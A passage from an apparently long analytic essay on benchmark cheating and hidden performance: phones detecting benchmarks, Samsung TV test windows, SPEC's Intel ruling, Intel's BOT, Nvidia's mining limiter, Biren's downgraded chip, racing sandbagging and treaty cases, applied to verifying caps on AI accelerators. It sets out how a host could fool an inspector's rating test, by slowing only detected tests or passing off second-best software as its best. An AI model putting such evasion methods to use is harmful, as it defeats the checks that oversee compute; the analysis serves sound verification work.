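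UL (2020) removed the PCMark scores of every phone with any of eight MediaTek chips, which affected more than 50 models from over 25 vendors. This was a broad response to AnandTech's data, which included a score comparison for only one phone, but the shared files made it defensible. UL described the removal as temporary.

Oppo doesn't seem to have fully understood what its phone was doing. It deleted the list in an update, but the settings stayed in the phone's memory and kept working until the owner restored the factory defaults. MediaTek had shipped the mechanism switched on, whereas Bosch had supplied Volkswagen with a function and left the carmaker to enter the numbers. The firm that assembled a server could therefore honestly deny cheating to an accelerator inspector, even if the server contained a chip built to cheat.

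### The REDMAGIC 11 Pro

The practice has not died out. In March 2026 Saityo, a Japanese-language YouTuber, published suspicious results for the REDMAGIC 11 Pro, a gaming phone from the Chinese company Nubia. UL Solutions obtained the phones and found scores up to 24% higher in the public 3DMark app than in a private, renamed copy (*3DMark delisting of REDMAGIC 11 Pro phones*, 2026).

The faster behaviour resembled the phone's "Diablo" mode, a high-power setting for games. It came on by default when 3DMark was running, and UL's testers could not find a way to turn it off. Parts of the phone's surface got hotter than 50 °C. UL removed the REDMAGIC 11 Pro and Pro+ from its rankings in April.

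### The makers' defences

UL Solutions' *Benchmark Rules and Guidelines* require a device to run the benchmark as it would any other application. Manufacturers may overclock a phone (run it above its normal speed) if they do so for all apps all the time. They may also offer an optional performance mode if it is off by default and the user chooses it. The rules forbid detecting the benchmark by name, apart from narrow exceptions such as a known software conflict that UL has approved in advance. A company that breaks the rules loses its score whether or not it meant to deceive.

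Samsung said in 2013 that the Galaxy S4's top graphics speed was also available to its browser, gallery, camera and video player, and that it slowed certain games to avoid overloading the phone. Lal Shimpi and Klug (2013) tested each of those apps in *Update on GPU Optimizations in Galaxy S 4*. The browser, gallery and video player never went above 266 MHz, and the camera reached 532 MHz for no more than a second at a time. They thought the reason for slowing games made sense, since the extra speed generates a lot of heat. But that doesn't explain why benchmarks, which are supposed to predict how games will run, were exempt. Samsung's arrangement would fail the rule on optional modes because users had no switch.

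Another defence is that benchmarks are heavy work and phones naturally speed up for heavy work. Huawei said this about the Ascend P7 in 2014, and Samsung said something similar. Nubia, in its first statement about the REDMAGIC, which PhoneArena printed in full, described assessing each app's load in real time. This argument fails because a renamed copy of the benchmark creates exactly the same load but doesn't get the same speed.

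Huawei was more candid in 2018. Wang Chenglu, its head of consumer software, told Frumusanu and Cutress that competitors in China posted unrealistic scores and that Huawei could not stay silent. Android Authority (2018) reported that the company also confirmed in writing that its software recognised benchmarking apps and switched to a "Performance Mode". Huawei promised to make that mode available to users. UL accepted this remedy, so the same phone could legitimately post the same high score once its owner turned the mode on.

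Nubia later appealed to transparency, saying in Android Authority's *Nubia defends the ethics of REDMAGIC 11 Pro benchmark manipulation* (2026) that owners can unlock the same performance for any demanding app through Diablo Mode. If so, the benchmarked speed is available to them, which Samsung could not claim in 2013. The phone still fails UL's rule, because it raised performance without the user choosing it, and only for apps it recognised. PhoneArena's reviewer was inclined to be lenient, reasoning that the scores would be fair if the phone automatically gave heavy games the same boost. That is a reasonable point, and someone could check it by comparing a popular game with a renamed copy.

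MediaTek argued that a benchmark should show the full capabilities of a chip. UL replied that theoretical maximum performance has little value outside the industry and that buyers want to know how a phone runs their apps. UL is right about phones, but an inspector enforcing a cap would need the figure that MediaTek wanted to publish. If the Honor Play were an accelerator with adequate cooling, 127.36 would be the right figure, and 66.54 would understate its performance by almost half.

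UL's rule on optional modes would be a loophole in a rating test, because a host could switch on the fast mode after the test, just as it could raise a declared power limit.

### Samsung's televisions and the 10% window

Reviewers measure a television by displaying a plain rectangle, called a window, and reading its brightness and colours with an instrument. By convention the window usually covers 10% of the screen. In 2022 Vincent Teoh, who runs the YouTube channel HDTVTest, noticed that Samsung's S95B made films in high dynamic range (HDR, a format with a wider range of brightness) look a little brighter than on a reference monitor, even though its measurements at 10% were very accurate. According to Display Daily's *A Testing Scandal or Just ‘Early Days’?*, Teoh found that the set was accurate at 5%, 10% and 20% but inaccurate at 9% and other sizes.

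The review site FlatpanelsHD then found the same pattern in another Samsung model, the QN95B. Gruber (2022) quotes the site's report, which says that a 9% window bypasses the algorithm and calls the behaviour "deliberate cheating". *Samsung's QN95B Neo QLED TV appears to be cheating in HDR tests* (Matei, 2022) reports that the TV also briefly raised its peak brightness from about 1,300 to 2,300 nits (a unit of screen brightness). FlatpanelsHD never saw it reach that level in real use.

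Samsung first promised an update that would make brightness consistent across more window sizes. It then denied using any algorithm to produce particular test results, and said that its own tests and an independent organisation's had found accurate pictures at various sizes. Display Daily suggested an innocent explanation, that Samsung's engineers might have tuned the picture only at a few standard sizes. This could account for the accuracy at 5%, 10% and 20%, but it explains less well why the brightness would briefly jump by up to 80%.

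Two testers independently found, on two models, that these sets behaved differently at the standard sizes, so the evidence for that is good. The evidence about Samsung's intentions is weaker, and it is unclear how well the update worked. When a reader, Gecko (2022), asked on FlatpanelsHD's forum whether new firmware had fixed the problem, the reviewer did not yet know. Months later, another reader wrote that the problem still seemed to be there.

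### What a renamed copy would miss

Changing a name would not have exposed the televisions, because they reacted to the picture. A phone or an accelerator could likewise recognise a benchmark by its workload, which renaming doesn't change. The tester then has to alter the workload slightly, as Teoh did with the 9% window. This makes the results harder to compare, especially for accelerators, whose speed depends on the size of the multiplication even without cheating.

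Manufacturers can also find out about private versions of a benchmark. MediaTek's list included a corporate version of the graphics benchmark GFXBench that only a small group of people, including reviewers, used. Frumusanu considered this a huge red flag. Renaming a benchmark works only until the manufacturer learns the new name, so testers have to keep changing it.

A renamed copy of a benchmark shows only how a product treats unfamiliar programs. Samsung's Galaxy phones later slowed down games and other apps but not benchmarks, according to HotHardware's *Samsung Accused Of Blatant TV Benchmark Cheat, Promises A Software Fix?*. If a phone identifies the games by name, a benchmark with an unknown name runs just as fast as the public version, so comparing the two shows no difference. To detect the slowdown, the tester would have to give the benchmark the name of a game.

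Klug and Lal Shimpi recall that graphics card makers lowered a card's clock speed when it recognised FurMark, a program designed to make the card draw as much power as possible. They did this to prevent overheating and damage. Renaming a test could expose a simple version of this trick in an accelerator, because the renamed copy would run faster than the public one.

A more careful host could instead copy Huawei's arrangement, slowing down every program by default and exempting a list of its own training jobs. Any test the inspector brought would then run slowly whatever its name, so the public and disguised copies would get the same score. To detect the slowdown, the inspector would have to disguise the test as one of the exempt jobs or measure those jobs while they ran.

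## Where tuning for a benchmark becomes cheating

UL's rules settle the matter for phones by forbidding them to recognise a benchmark by name. Processors and accelerators need a finer distinction, because their speed depends heavily on the software that turns a program into instructions for the chip. Vendors improve that software all the time, and customers want them to. The improvements range from those that speed up almost every program to those that speed up only the benchmark, and vendors and testers still argue about the many cases in between.

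### Four ways to raise a score

Suppose a test asks an accelerator to multiply two tables of 8,192 by 8,192 numbers. The chip's maker could raise the score in four ways:

- **General optimisation:** The maker writes a better multiplication routine that works for tables of many sizes, so customers' programs also run faster.
- **Benchmark-specific optimisation:** The maker tunes a routine for exactly the tables in the test. The chip still does every multiplication and gets the right answer, but hardly any other program gains.
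- **Skipped work:** The software notices that the test always uses the same tables and returns a stored answer, or leaves out a part that the tester won't check.
- **Changed hardware state:** The software recognises the test and raises the clock speed or the power limit, which other programs don't get.

In most of the phone cases, including the Honor Play and MediaTek's "Sports Mode", the vendor changed the hardware's state. A tester can expose this by reading clock speeds and power draw, and can often expose skipped work by checking the output. It is harder to tell a general optimisation from a benchmark-specific one, because the tester has to find out how many other programs benefit and then decide how many are enough.

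The classic cases of skipped work involved graphics cards. In 2001 testers found that the driver (the software that controls the card) for ATI's Radeon 8500 ran the game Quake III faster by drawing it with coarser textures. The driver recognised the game by its name, so the extra speed disappeared when the testers changed "Quake" to "Quack". People still cite the case. The FPS Review's *Geekbench Flags Intel iBOT Results as Potentially Invalid*, which covers a 2026 dispute, mentions it at the start.

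Two years after the Quack affair, Futuremark, the developer of the benchmark 3DMark03, found that Nvidia's driver left out parts of the scene that the benchmark's fixed camera would never show. A player who could look around freely would have seen the gaps. Tom's Hardware's *Industry group invalidates 2,600 official Intel CPU benchmarks* reports that in 2010 Nvidia accused AMD of gaining speed in real games by leaving driver settings switched off that would have improved the picture.

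### SPEC's standard of wide applicability

Benchmark-specific optimisation is harder to condemn, because the product does all the work the test requires. The Standard Performance Evaluation Corporation (SPEC), a non-profit consortium whose members include the big processor makers, has the most detailed rules on it. Its SPEC CPU 2017 benchmark consists of 43 programs, mostly taken from real applications. SPEC distributes them as source code, which each tester translates into machine instructions with a compiler. The score therefore reflects both the chip and the compiler. Intel writes its own compilers, and improving a compiler is a legitimate way to raise the score.

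SPEC reports two kinds of score. For the "base" score, the tester must use the same compiler settings for all programs in a suite that are written in the same language. For the optional "peak" score, the tester may choose settings for each program separately. Vendors have tuned individual programs extensively; in the early 1990s, one vendor set 18 parameters for a single SPEC program.

SPEC's (2020) rules for its 2017 benchmark require any method of gaining speed to work for "a class of programs larger than" the benchmark itself. The vendor must also document the method, support it and recommend it to customers. Compiler settings may not refer to the names of files, variables or subroutines in the test programs, and SPEC's tools check the answers, which rules out the cruder ways of skipping work. SPEC concedes that the exact line is sometimes hard to draw.

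In 2024 SPEC ruled that Intel had gone too far in tuning for xalancbmk, a test program that converts XML documents into web pages and other formats. SPEC attached a note to every affected result, including an older one in SPEC (2023). According to the note, Intel's compiler used "a priori knowledge of the SPEC code and dataset" to make a change that would apply to few other programs. SPEC said it would publish no more results that relied on the change.

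Tom's Hardware reports more than 2,600 marked results, mostly for servers with Intel's Sapphire Rapids processors, and cites an estimate by the news site Phoronix that the change could raise the overall integer score by 9%. SPEC calculates that score as a geometric mean over ten programs, so if xalancbmk alone produced a 9% gain, it must have run about 2.4 times as fast (1.09¹⁰ = 2.37).

The effect of the change is visible in published results. ServeTheHome's *Impact of Intel Compiler Optimizations on SPEC CPU2017 Example* compared a marked result with one for a newer processor that had nearly identical cores and higher clock speeds. The newer chip, tested with a later compiler that lacked the change, was faster on nine of the ten programs but clearly slower on xalancbmk. The two servers also came from different manufacturers, so this wasn't a controlled experiment, but a drop in just that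 one program is hard to explain by anything other than the missing compiler change.

A compiler change that relies on knowing which documents are in the xalancbmk test may not help customers with different documents, even though the benchmark comes from real software. People who use that software may have benefited too, but SPEC's note doesn't describe the change in detail, so outsiders can't judge from it how narrow the change was.

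The consequences were mild. SPEC left the marked results in its database for historical reference, and Intel had already dropped the optimisation from its compiler. An inspector should worry about how long the problem lasted, because the affected compiler versions started with 2022.0 and vendors published results with them for a long time before the ruling. Under its rules, SPEC assumes that testers are honest and relies on peer review and reproducible results, with no independent auditor. Reproducing these results would not have exposed the problem, because anyone with the same compiler would have got the same inflated score.

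### A numerical test for narrowness

SPEC has since tried to make its principle testable. SPEC (2026) released a successor, SPEC CPU 2026, on 5 May with 52 benchmarks drawn from 38 applications. The suite's rules ban "benchmark specials", which SPEC defines as methods tuned so narrowly to one of the suite's programs that they would not reasonably apply to independently written, real-world code.

A method counts as a special if someone shows any of three things:

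- It recognises the benchmark by a name, a file path or something similar.
- The compiler contains pieces of the benchmark's code or data.
- The method depends on information that could only have come from the benchmark.

A vendor can clear a method by showing that it speeds up some part of at least one independent, real-world program by more than 1.75%, comparing the median of ten runs with the method on to the median of ten with it off. If the evidence conflicts, or neither side has provided any, SPEC considers less conclusive evidence. It counts against a method if its preconditions are too specific to occur in ordinary programs, and in its favour if a community compiler, which many parties develop together, has adopted it.

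This is much easier to apply than the old principle, but a 1.75% gain on one outside program is a low threshold. A compiler team could double a SPEC score, search through thousands of programs until it found one that gained 2%, and pass. A critic would then have to show that the method recognised the benchmark or depended on prior knowledge of it, which is difficult without seeing the compiler's source code.

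Like emissions law, the rules have the advantage of not requiring proof of intent. They depend on what information the method needs and what else it speeds up, both of which an engineer can check.

### Intel's Binary Optimization Tool

Intel tuned its products for a benchmark again in March 2026, this time openly. Its Binary Optimization Tool (BOT) changes the instructions in a compiled program so that it runs faster on certain new Intel processors. The tool works only on programs that Intel has prepared it for. That month, Intel (2026) listed twelve games and one benchmark, Geekbench 6, which it labelled a "Proof of Concept".

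Primate Labs, which makes Geekbench, warned that the tool raised overall scores by up to 8% and scores on some individual tasks by up to 40%. The company could not yet tell which results had used the tool, so it put a warning on every Geekbench 6 result from a processor that supported it.

Geekbench's developer tested Intel's iBOT on a laptop and found that it raised overall scores by 5.5%, according to Tom's Hardware's *Geekbench investigates up to 30% jump with Intel's iBOT*. Some tasks gained nothing, but removing an object from a picture ran 24.6% faster, and processing a high dynamic range image ran 28.5% faster.

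Primate Labs found that the tool had vectorised much of the code in the image task. Ordinary instructions work on one value at a time, while vector instructions work on several at once, in this case eight. Over 100 runs, the number of ordinary instructions fell from 220 billion to 84.6 billion, and vector instructions rose from 1.25 billion to 18.3 billion. Programmers often vectorise code by hand, and it is a legitimate way to make a program faster.

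The tool chose its programs in a suspicious way, by calculating a checksum, a number derived from a file's contents that changes if even one byte changes. When Primate Labs tried the tool on a new version, Geekbench 6.7, the gain disappeared. Club386's *Geekbench is unhappy about Intel's Binary Optimisation due to potentially inflated scores* reports differences of 0.0% for a single core and 0.9% for all cores together.

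Primate Labs' *Geekbench 6.7* (2026) states that scores from the new version are fully comparable with those from 6.3, so the work was essentially the same and only the file had changed. The update therefore served as a disguised workload, as a second version of GLBenchmark had for the Galaxy S4. Renaming the file would not have been enough, because that does not change its checksum. Geekbench 6.7 also detects the tool itself and marks such results as invalid.

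Intel has a decent defence. Users have to switch the tool on, and HotHardware's *Geekbench Warns Intel's New Optimization Tool Can Skew CPU Benchmark Results* credits the company with being very open about Geekbench in its guide for reviewers. Overclock3D's *Geekbench declares all Intel Core Ultra PLUS CPU benchmarks potentially “invalid”* notes that the tool does not skip work and delivers the same results. PC Gamer's *Geekbench warns that Intel's BOT tool for the new Arrow Lake Plus* says that every modern processor already translates programs into its own internal instructions, so the tool arguably does more of the same. By June Intel had extended the tool to seven more games, which makes it hard to dismiss as a trick for one benchmark.

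Primate Labs had two good replies. The first was that Intel's public documentation mentioned only reordering instructions, a much simpler change than vectorising them, according to PC Gamer's *Geekbench says enabling Intel BOT paints an 'unrealistic picture' of CPU performance*. The second was that the tool supports so few programs that a Geekbench score that includes it is of little use to a buyer who wants to know how fast the chip will run everything else.

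For Geekbench, BOT is a benchmark-specific optimisation that still performs all of the benchmark's work. Intel told reviewers about it and left it off by default, so it isn't a defeat device in any useful sense. But the score alone would still mislead a buyer, and Primate Labs was right to separate those results from the rest.

### Recognition by name in AI software

MLPerf is the main benchmark for AI hardware. Its *Inference Rules*, which apply to running finished models, forbid software and systems from detecting a benchmark and behaving differently for it. They also forbid building in any information about the content of the test data, which would have covered what SPEC alleged Intel's compiler did. *MLPerf-Inference Audit Guidelines* (Jiang, 2022) allows MLPerf's auditors to examine anything they find suspicious, even if it isn't on their checklist.

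MLPerf's ban on detection suits a cap better than SPEC's rules, which are about methods that make a benchmark faster, because a ban on behaving "differently" also covers a chip that slows down. But companies enter MLPerf to look good, so its auditors have had little reason to practise looking for chips that are too slow.

Recognition by name can also occur outside benchmarks. In 2025 developers reported that some kernels, small programs that run on an accelerator, ran faster on Nvidia's hardware if their names contained the word "cutlass". The blogger maknee, in *Maybe consider putting "cutlass" in your CUDA/Triton kernels*, traced the report to a tutorial for Triton, a programming language for accelerators. Someone had added the word to a kernel's name and gained 100 to 150 trillion operations per second, equal to 5–8% of the H100's advertised peak at 8 bits.

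CUTLASS is Nvidia's library of fast matrix multiplication routines. In *CUDA black magic*, dsl-learn published two files that differ only in their function names. Anyone can reproduce the effect by translating the files into machine code with a standard Nvidia tool. Since nothing else differs, Nvidia's software must change its output based on the name.

Nvidia could plausibly have had an innocent reason for checking the name. Its engineers may have tested an optimisation on their own library but not trusted it on other people's code, and checking the name was a quick way to limit it. The evidence comes from outside developers and doesn't show what Nvidia intended.

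The case doesn't fit neatly into any of the four categories. The kernel does all its work, and outsiders could get the extra speed once they knew the word, so the optimisation was not specific to a benchmark. MLPerf's rule probably wouldn't apply either, because CUTLASS is a library. The case may be best described as a fairly general optimisation that most programs didn't receive. This matters more to an inspector than how the case is classified, because a rating test built around a kernel with any other name could have underrated the chip without anyone lying, and the inspector could easily have missed the cause.

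### Why slow software is such a good excuse

All of these disputes were about added speed. A host that wants a low rating can instead leave an optimisation out. The rules against cheating offer little help here, because legitimate software differences are often larger than the ones that caused the scandals.

Changing only the compiler can make a big difference to a benchmark score. ServeTheHome's *The Case For Compilers* ran SPEC CPU 2026 on three computers with two versions of LLVM, a widely used open-source compiler. The newer version raised the overall scores by 1.5% to 7.9%. On one program, which searches encrypted data, the gains were 63% on the Intel machine, 90% on the AMD and 129% on the Nvidia. ServeTheHome could not say which of the compiler's many changes was responsible.

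A gain of 129% made the program about 2.3 times as fast, close to the 2.4 times that Phoronix's estimate implies for xalancbmk. The xalancbmk jump led SPEC to mark thousands of results, while the 129% gain looks like ordinary progress in an open-source project. The size of a jump therefore can't show whether it is legitimate, and neither can the fact that it affects one program far more than the rest.

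Accelerators show similar differences. PyTorch's *CUDA-Free Inference for LLMs* describes running two language models with kernels written entirely in Triton. The models reached 76–78% of the speed of the usual software on the H100 and 62–82% on the older A100. The usual software relies mainly on CUDA, Nvidia's own programming system. These figures are a few years old and Triton has improved, but they came from engineers who were trying to make the models run fast.

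A more recent figure is larger. Spheron's *CUTLASS CuTe DSL*, a vendor's blog post, reports a test by the cloud company Lambda on Nvidia's B200. A highly tuned kernel called FlashAttention-4 reached 1,613 trillion operations per second, or 71% of the chip's peak. It was 2.7 times as fast as a Triton version of the same kernel, which would put the Triton version at about 26% of peak. The comparison is second-hand and covers only attention, the step in which a language model relates each token to the others, so a whole model would show a smaller difference. Still, both versions do the same job on the same chip, so an inspector shown only the Triton version would have no obvious reason to suspect anything.

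Under a cap, a host whose test software reached 77% of the speed of the software it really uses could hold 30% more computing power than the agreement allows. It would only have to present its second-best software as its best, without changing a clock speed or hiding a test detector in the firmware. If an inspector complains, the host can answer that its engineers haven't finished optimising for that chip. In many cases this would be true, as AMD's difficulties with the MI300X showed.

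Two of SPEC's principles would make the problem worse if negotiators copied them unchanged. SPEC wants results that ordinary customers can obtain, so it excludes compilers that exist only inside the vendor's company. Under a cap, a private compiler could make the host's chips faster than their rating.

SPEC also excludes speed-ups that help only one program, which makes sense for a buyer who will run many different programs. But a state might use tens of thousands of accelerators to train one model for months. An optimisation that works only for that model would be worthless to most buyers but would raise the state's real computing power throughout the training. The same would be true of a tool like BOT if the host prepared it for its own training software.

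SPEC's methods also depend on having an optimisation to examine. If its committee is suspicious of a speed-up, it can ask for the source code, switch the optimisation off and run the program again. An inspector who suspects that an optimisation is missing can't test for it this way, and the host can truthfully disclose every setting it used in the test. The inspector needs an independent estimate of how fast the chip should be, either from other users of the same chip or from engineers who can write fast software for it themselves.

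## Cases of performance lowered or hidden to meet a limit

Samsung, Huawei and Intel made their products look faster, so their scandals are weak evidence that a host would make an accelerator look slower by presenting its second-best software as its best. Better evidence comes from companies and governments that had to stay under a limit. Some made a product slower, and others hid its real performance. None is known to have slowed an accelerator for a rating test, so each case supports only part of the worry.

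### Nvidia's limit on cryptocurrency mining

In early 2021, graphics cards were scarce, partly because people were buying them to mine the cryptocurrency Ethereum. Mining then meant repeatedly guessing answers to a numerical puzzle. The more guesses a card made per second (its hash rate), the more its owner earned. Graphics cards suit both mining and AI because they do thousands of simple calculations at once.

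NVIDIA's *GeForce Is Made for Gaming, CMP Is Made to Mine* announced that drivers for the new RTX 3060 card would detect "specific attributes" of the Ethereum algorithm and cut the hash rate by about half. The stated purpose was to leave more cards for gamers. NVIDIA announced a separate line of processors for miners at the same time, so it probably also had a commercial reason to keep the two groups of customers apart.

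The driver recognised mining, but a card's owner can replace its driver, so Nvidia needed another way to stop owners from installing one without the limit. Its spokesman described a "secure handshake" between the driver, the chip and the card's firmware, Tom's Hardware reported in February 2021. *NVIDIA Updates GeForce RTX 3060 Ethereum Throttle* (Smith, 2021) reports that, besides detecting the mining algorithm, the limiter checked whether the card had a monitor attached and whether it was using a very narrow connection to the rest of the computer. A missing monitor and a narrow connection are both signs of a mining rig, much as an unmoving steering wheel was a sign that a Volkswagen was probably on rollers.

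The limit lasted less than a month. In March 2021 Nvidia released a test driver for developers that lacked the full limiting code, and two news sites confirmed that it let the RTX 3060 mine at full speed. AnandTech's *NVIDIA Fumbles, Releases GeForce RTX 3060 Driver Without Anti-Mining Throttle* quotes Nvidia's explanation that the driver "inadvertently included code used for internal development".

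Nvidia could not take the driver back from people who had downloaded it, so it changed the cards. Cards shipped from mid-May would not work with any driver older than a set version. Smith guessed that Nvidia had permanently blown one or two fuses in each new chip. The chip would then reject old firmware, the new firmware would reject old drivers, and the new drivers would enforce the limit.

The revised cards kept the same name and packaging, so two RTX 3060s could respond differently to the same driver, depending on when Nvidia had made them. An inspector who tests a few chips and assumes that every chip with the same label behaves alike could be seriously mistaken. Nvidia was more open about three other models, which had first gone on sale without a limit. Nvidia's *A Further Step to Getting GeForce Cards into the Hands of Gamers* said that newly made, limited versions would carry the label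 "Lite Hash Rate" on the box.

Miners gradually found ways around the limit. By May 2022 the mining company NiceHash had software that recovered 90% of the full speed on two of the newest limited cards, according to Tom's Hardware's *NiceHash Announces 90% LHRv3 Unlock for RTX 3050 and 3080 12GB*. Nvidia dropped the limit that October, after Ethereum had stopped using mining. PC Gamer's *Nvidia kills mostly meaningless crypto-mining limiter on RTX 30-series GPUs* tested an RTX 3080 Ti on a similar cryptocurrency before and after the change. The new driver alone raised the card's hash rate from 75 million to over 103 million guesses per second.

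A manufacturer can slow one kind of work on a parallel processor without slowing the rest, and later restore that speed with a software update. AI work can also be slowed. In *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance*, Ma and Forzani (2026) simulated an Nvidia accelerator and slowed AI calculations by up to 80% with very little added circuitry.

Nvidia announced the limiter, and it slowed the cards in real use, so it was not a defeat device. Ethereum mining was also easy to recognise because it repeats one fixed algorithm, and a rating test that always ran the same published program would be about as easy. A test that looked like the host's own training would be much harder to target, because the limiter would have to slow the inspector's job without slowing the host's.

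A bigger difference is that many of the people who had Nvidia's cards wanted the limit gone. Thousands of miners owned them, could measure the loss at home and had money to gain from undoing it. Under a cap, the people with daily access to the chips would work for the host and would have little reason to expose a mechanism that protected it. The inspector would have one advantage, though. Nvidia's limit failed because a full-speed driver for internal use got out, and a host that slowed its chips only for tests would also need to keep full-speed software somewhere in the building for its own work.

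### Biren, Alibaba and the 600-gigabyte threshold

Chip designers in China had a more direct reason to make their products look slower. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China from that October. The rule also affected chips designed by Chinese companies, because those companies relied on the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, which uses American equipment.

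The new control covered only chips that had a TPP of at least 4,800 and could exchange at least 600 gigabytes per second with other chips, not counting memory. Biren, a Chinese start-up, had designed the BR100, which exceeded both thresholds. TSMC was unsure whether Biren's chips complied and suspended work for the company.

Biren then lowered the BR100's transfer rate from 640 to 576 gigabytes per second, according to TechNode's *Alibaba and Biren slow chip performance to bypass US sanctions* (2022), which summarises a Financial Times report based on six sources. According to SemiAnalysis' *How China’s Biren Is Attempting To Evade US Sanctions*, the chip had eight of Biren's own links, at 64 gigabytes per second each, and another connection at 128. The total was therefore 640 with eight links (512 + 128) and 576 with seven (448 + 128).

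This 10% cut did not reduce the chip's arithmetic speed. By Biren's own figures, the BR100 could perform 2,048 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, a TPP of 16,384. Biren and the American rule counted operations slightly differently, but the chip was clearly far above the rule's threshold of 4,800. Because the rule covered only chips that met both conditions, Biren could try to escape it by slightly reducing whichever quality it could most easily spare. A host might do the same in a rating test by slowing a part of the chip that the test relied on heavily but the host's own work did not.

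There is less evidence about Alibaba. TechNode cited a source familiar with the company's chip unit, T-Head, who said the unit was studying how to alter a new AI chip and that the change could take months and cost more than $10 million. A T-Head spokesperson said its core products were only for Alibaba's own use and complied with all relevant regulations. Alibaba had a motive and was apparently considering a redesign, but this doesn't show that it ever slowed a chip.

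SemiAnalysis called Biren's change an attempt to evade the sanctions. That is too harsh if the eighth link was permanently disabled, because a company that openly sells a slower chip to stay under a threshold is complying with the rule, even if the people who wrote the rule dislike the result. Nvidia introduced a slower chip for China at about the same time, according to TechSpot's *China slows down its processors, Nvidia unveils less-powerful chip*. Bloomberg Law's *China AI Chipmakers Downgrade Designs to Keep TSMC Access* (2024) reports that two other Chinese designers, MetaX and Enflame, sent TSMC downgraded designs in late 2023.

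Disabling the eighth link would not reliably limit the chip if someone could switch it back on. SemiAnalysis argued that the US government would have no way to check that Biren had really disabled the link. A Biren employee had earlier told SemiAnalysis that the company planned to use all eight. ArentFox Schiff's *Summary of ECCN Changes* (2022), a law firm's guide, quotes the rule as covering chips that "have or are programmable to have" the listed transfer rate, so a link that firmware merely switched off would still count.

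An agreement with a cap could use the same wording, so that a chip would earn a lower rating only if its designer had omitted or destroyed a circuit and declared this. But a speed test can't distinguish a destroyed link from a dormant one, since neither carries data. Someone would have to examine the chip itself or the way its maker disables the link.

On 9 September 2022, less than a month before the rule, Biren announced that its smaller chip, the BR104, had beaten Nvidia's A100 in MLPerf. Jon Peddie Research's *China’s Biren to feel the heat of US sanctions* points out that this became awkward when Biren had to prove that its chips fell below thresholds set at roughly the A100's level. Performance claims made before a limit existed could give an inspector an independent estimate of what a chip can do.

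Biren's change came to light without a speed test because the company published the new specification and journalists found people who would talk about it. A host with its own factory would be harder to monitor, since no foreign manufacturer could demand proof before making the chips. In October 2023, regulators dropped the transfer rate as a criterion and added a limit on performance density, which relates a chip's performance to its size. Export Compliance Daily quotes the bureau's explanation that some chips below the old limits were still useful for training advanced AI with military applications.

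### Hidden pace in endurance racing

Sandbagging, or deliberately going slow, is a long-standing problem in motor racing, and there are rules against it. Some endurance races put very different cars in one class. To keep the racing close, organisers add weight to the faster cars or fit a smaller restrictor, a part that limits the air reaching the engine. This system is called balance of performance. The adjustments are based on data about each car, so a team that looks slow beforehand may get a lighter handicap.

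In January 2016 five Lamborghini Huracáns competed in the 24-hour race at Daytona, Florida. One of them set the fastest lap in its class, more than 1.3 seconds quicker than the winning Audi's best, according to Tate's *Lamborghini teams handed penalties for BoP violations in Rolex 24*. That is only about 1% of a lap, but it was a huge gap in a class that the organisers had tried to make equal.

RACER (2016) reported that the organiser, the International Motor Sports Association (IMSA), impounded and tested the Lamborghinis' engines after the race. IMSA then added five minutes to each car's time, which dropped the highest-placed car from fifth to tenth, according to Autosport's *Lamborghini punished for Daytona 24 Hours sandbagging*. Lamborghini also lost championship points and had to pay $25,000. The rule dated from 2014, and On Pit Road reported that IMSA had never penalised anyone under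 it before.

It's less clear what Lamborghini had done. The company replied that the cars had always complied with the technical regulations and had passed both the post-race inspection and further engine tests (RACER, *Lamborghini questions Daytona penalty*, 2016). Jalopnik's *Every Lambo At Daytona Was Penalized* mentions an allegation that the cars had used an unapproved restrictor, which would be a different offence from deliberately driving slowly before the race.

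IMSA did not have to settle this because its rule was broad enough to apply either way. Frontstretch (2016) quotes the rule, which lets IMSA penalise anyone who gives false information, tries to influence the balancing process, or "displays a level of performance beyond the expected result". IMSA can apply the third ground without proving intent or knowing the mechanism. An agreement on computing power could include a similar rule, so that a chip that ran well above its rating in service would count as a breach, or at least trigger a new rating.

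The rule would need a much wider margin for chips, because a new software release can legitimately speed up an accelerator by far more than the 1% that racing officials could treat as damning. A host would therefore often exceed its old rating innocently. Hidden speed is also harder to detect in chips. A racing team gains nothing from it until the car runs in front of rivals, officials and timing equipment, whereas a state could use its chips' hidden speed in a closed building for years.

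### The cruiser Gorizia

Governments have also misstated what they own to stay under a treaty limit. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited cruisers to 10,000 tons of standard displacement, the weight of a ship ready for sea but without fuel. Italy, a party to the treaty, commissioned the cruiser Gorizia in 1931. Military Wiki's *Italian cruiser Gorizia* gives its standard displacement as 11,683 tons, about 17% over the limit. Some of the excess was armour, so the ship was better protected than the treaty allowed.

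The Gorizia's excess weight was discovered by accident. In August 1936 the ship was off Spain during the civil war when aviation fuel exploded on board and blew out part of the bow. It had to stop at Gibraltar, a British naval base, for emergency repairs. According to Last Stand on Zombie Island, a naval history blog, dockyard workers and Royal Navy staff could easily see that the ship was much heavier and better armoured than Italy had declared. They reported this to their superiors, but the Foreign Secretary, Anthony Eden, never raised it with the Italian government.

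The sources for the Gibraltar episode are weaker than those for the other cases. The blog gives no details of how the British worked out the weight, but it can be done from the shape of the hull and how deep it sits. These give the volume of water the ship displaces, and that water weighs the same as the ship. The fuel and other stores that the treaty did not count are then subtracted.

Italy could have made the ship lighter for the occasion only by removing fuel, ammunition or equipment, and the British would have noticed much of that. In this respect a cruiser is far easier to inspect than an accelerator, which can be set to run at half speed for an afternoon without any visible change. The treaty nonetheless relied on governments to declare their own tonnages and gave nobody a right to inspect, so foreign experts got close to the hull only because of an explosion.

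Britain had good evidence of a violation, but Eden chose not to raise it. That may have been sensible, since the treaty was due to expire at the end of the year and the British government had other quarrels with Italy to manage. A cap could face the same problem, because better measurements do little for an agreement if the government that receives them does not want to confront the violator.

### Soviet missile tests and the START rules

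The United States and the Soviet Union had a harder measuring problem, because each wanted to know the performance of weapons it could not examine directly. During a test flight, a missile radios measurements such as its acceleration to engineers on the ground. The other side can intercept these signals, called telemetry, and use them to calculate properties such as the missile's throw-weight, which is the weight of the warheads and associated equipment it can send towards a target. For example, an analyst who knows a rocket's thrust and acceleration can work out its weight.

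SALT II, a 1979 arms control agreement, allowed each side to introduce one new type of long-range missile. Each side could also modernise old types, as long as certain properties, including throw-weight, stayed within 5% of the original. The Soviet Union described its SS-25 missile as a modernised SS-13, but the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency said that the SS-25's throw-weight was 50% greater. *Two Sticking Points of SALT*, an American press article from the 1980s, reports that the Soviet chief of staff, Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, replied that the Americans had underestimated the old missile and overestimated the new one.

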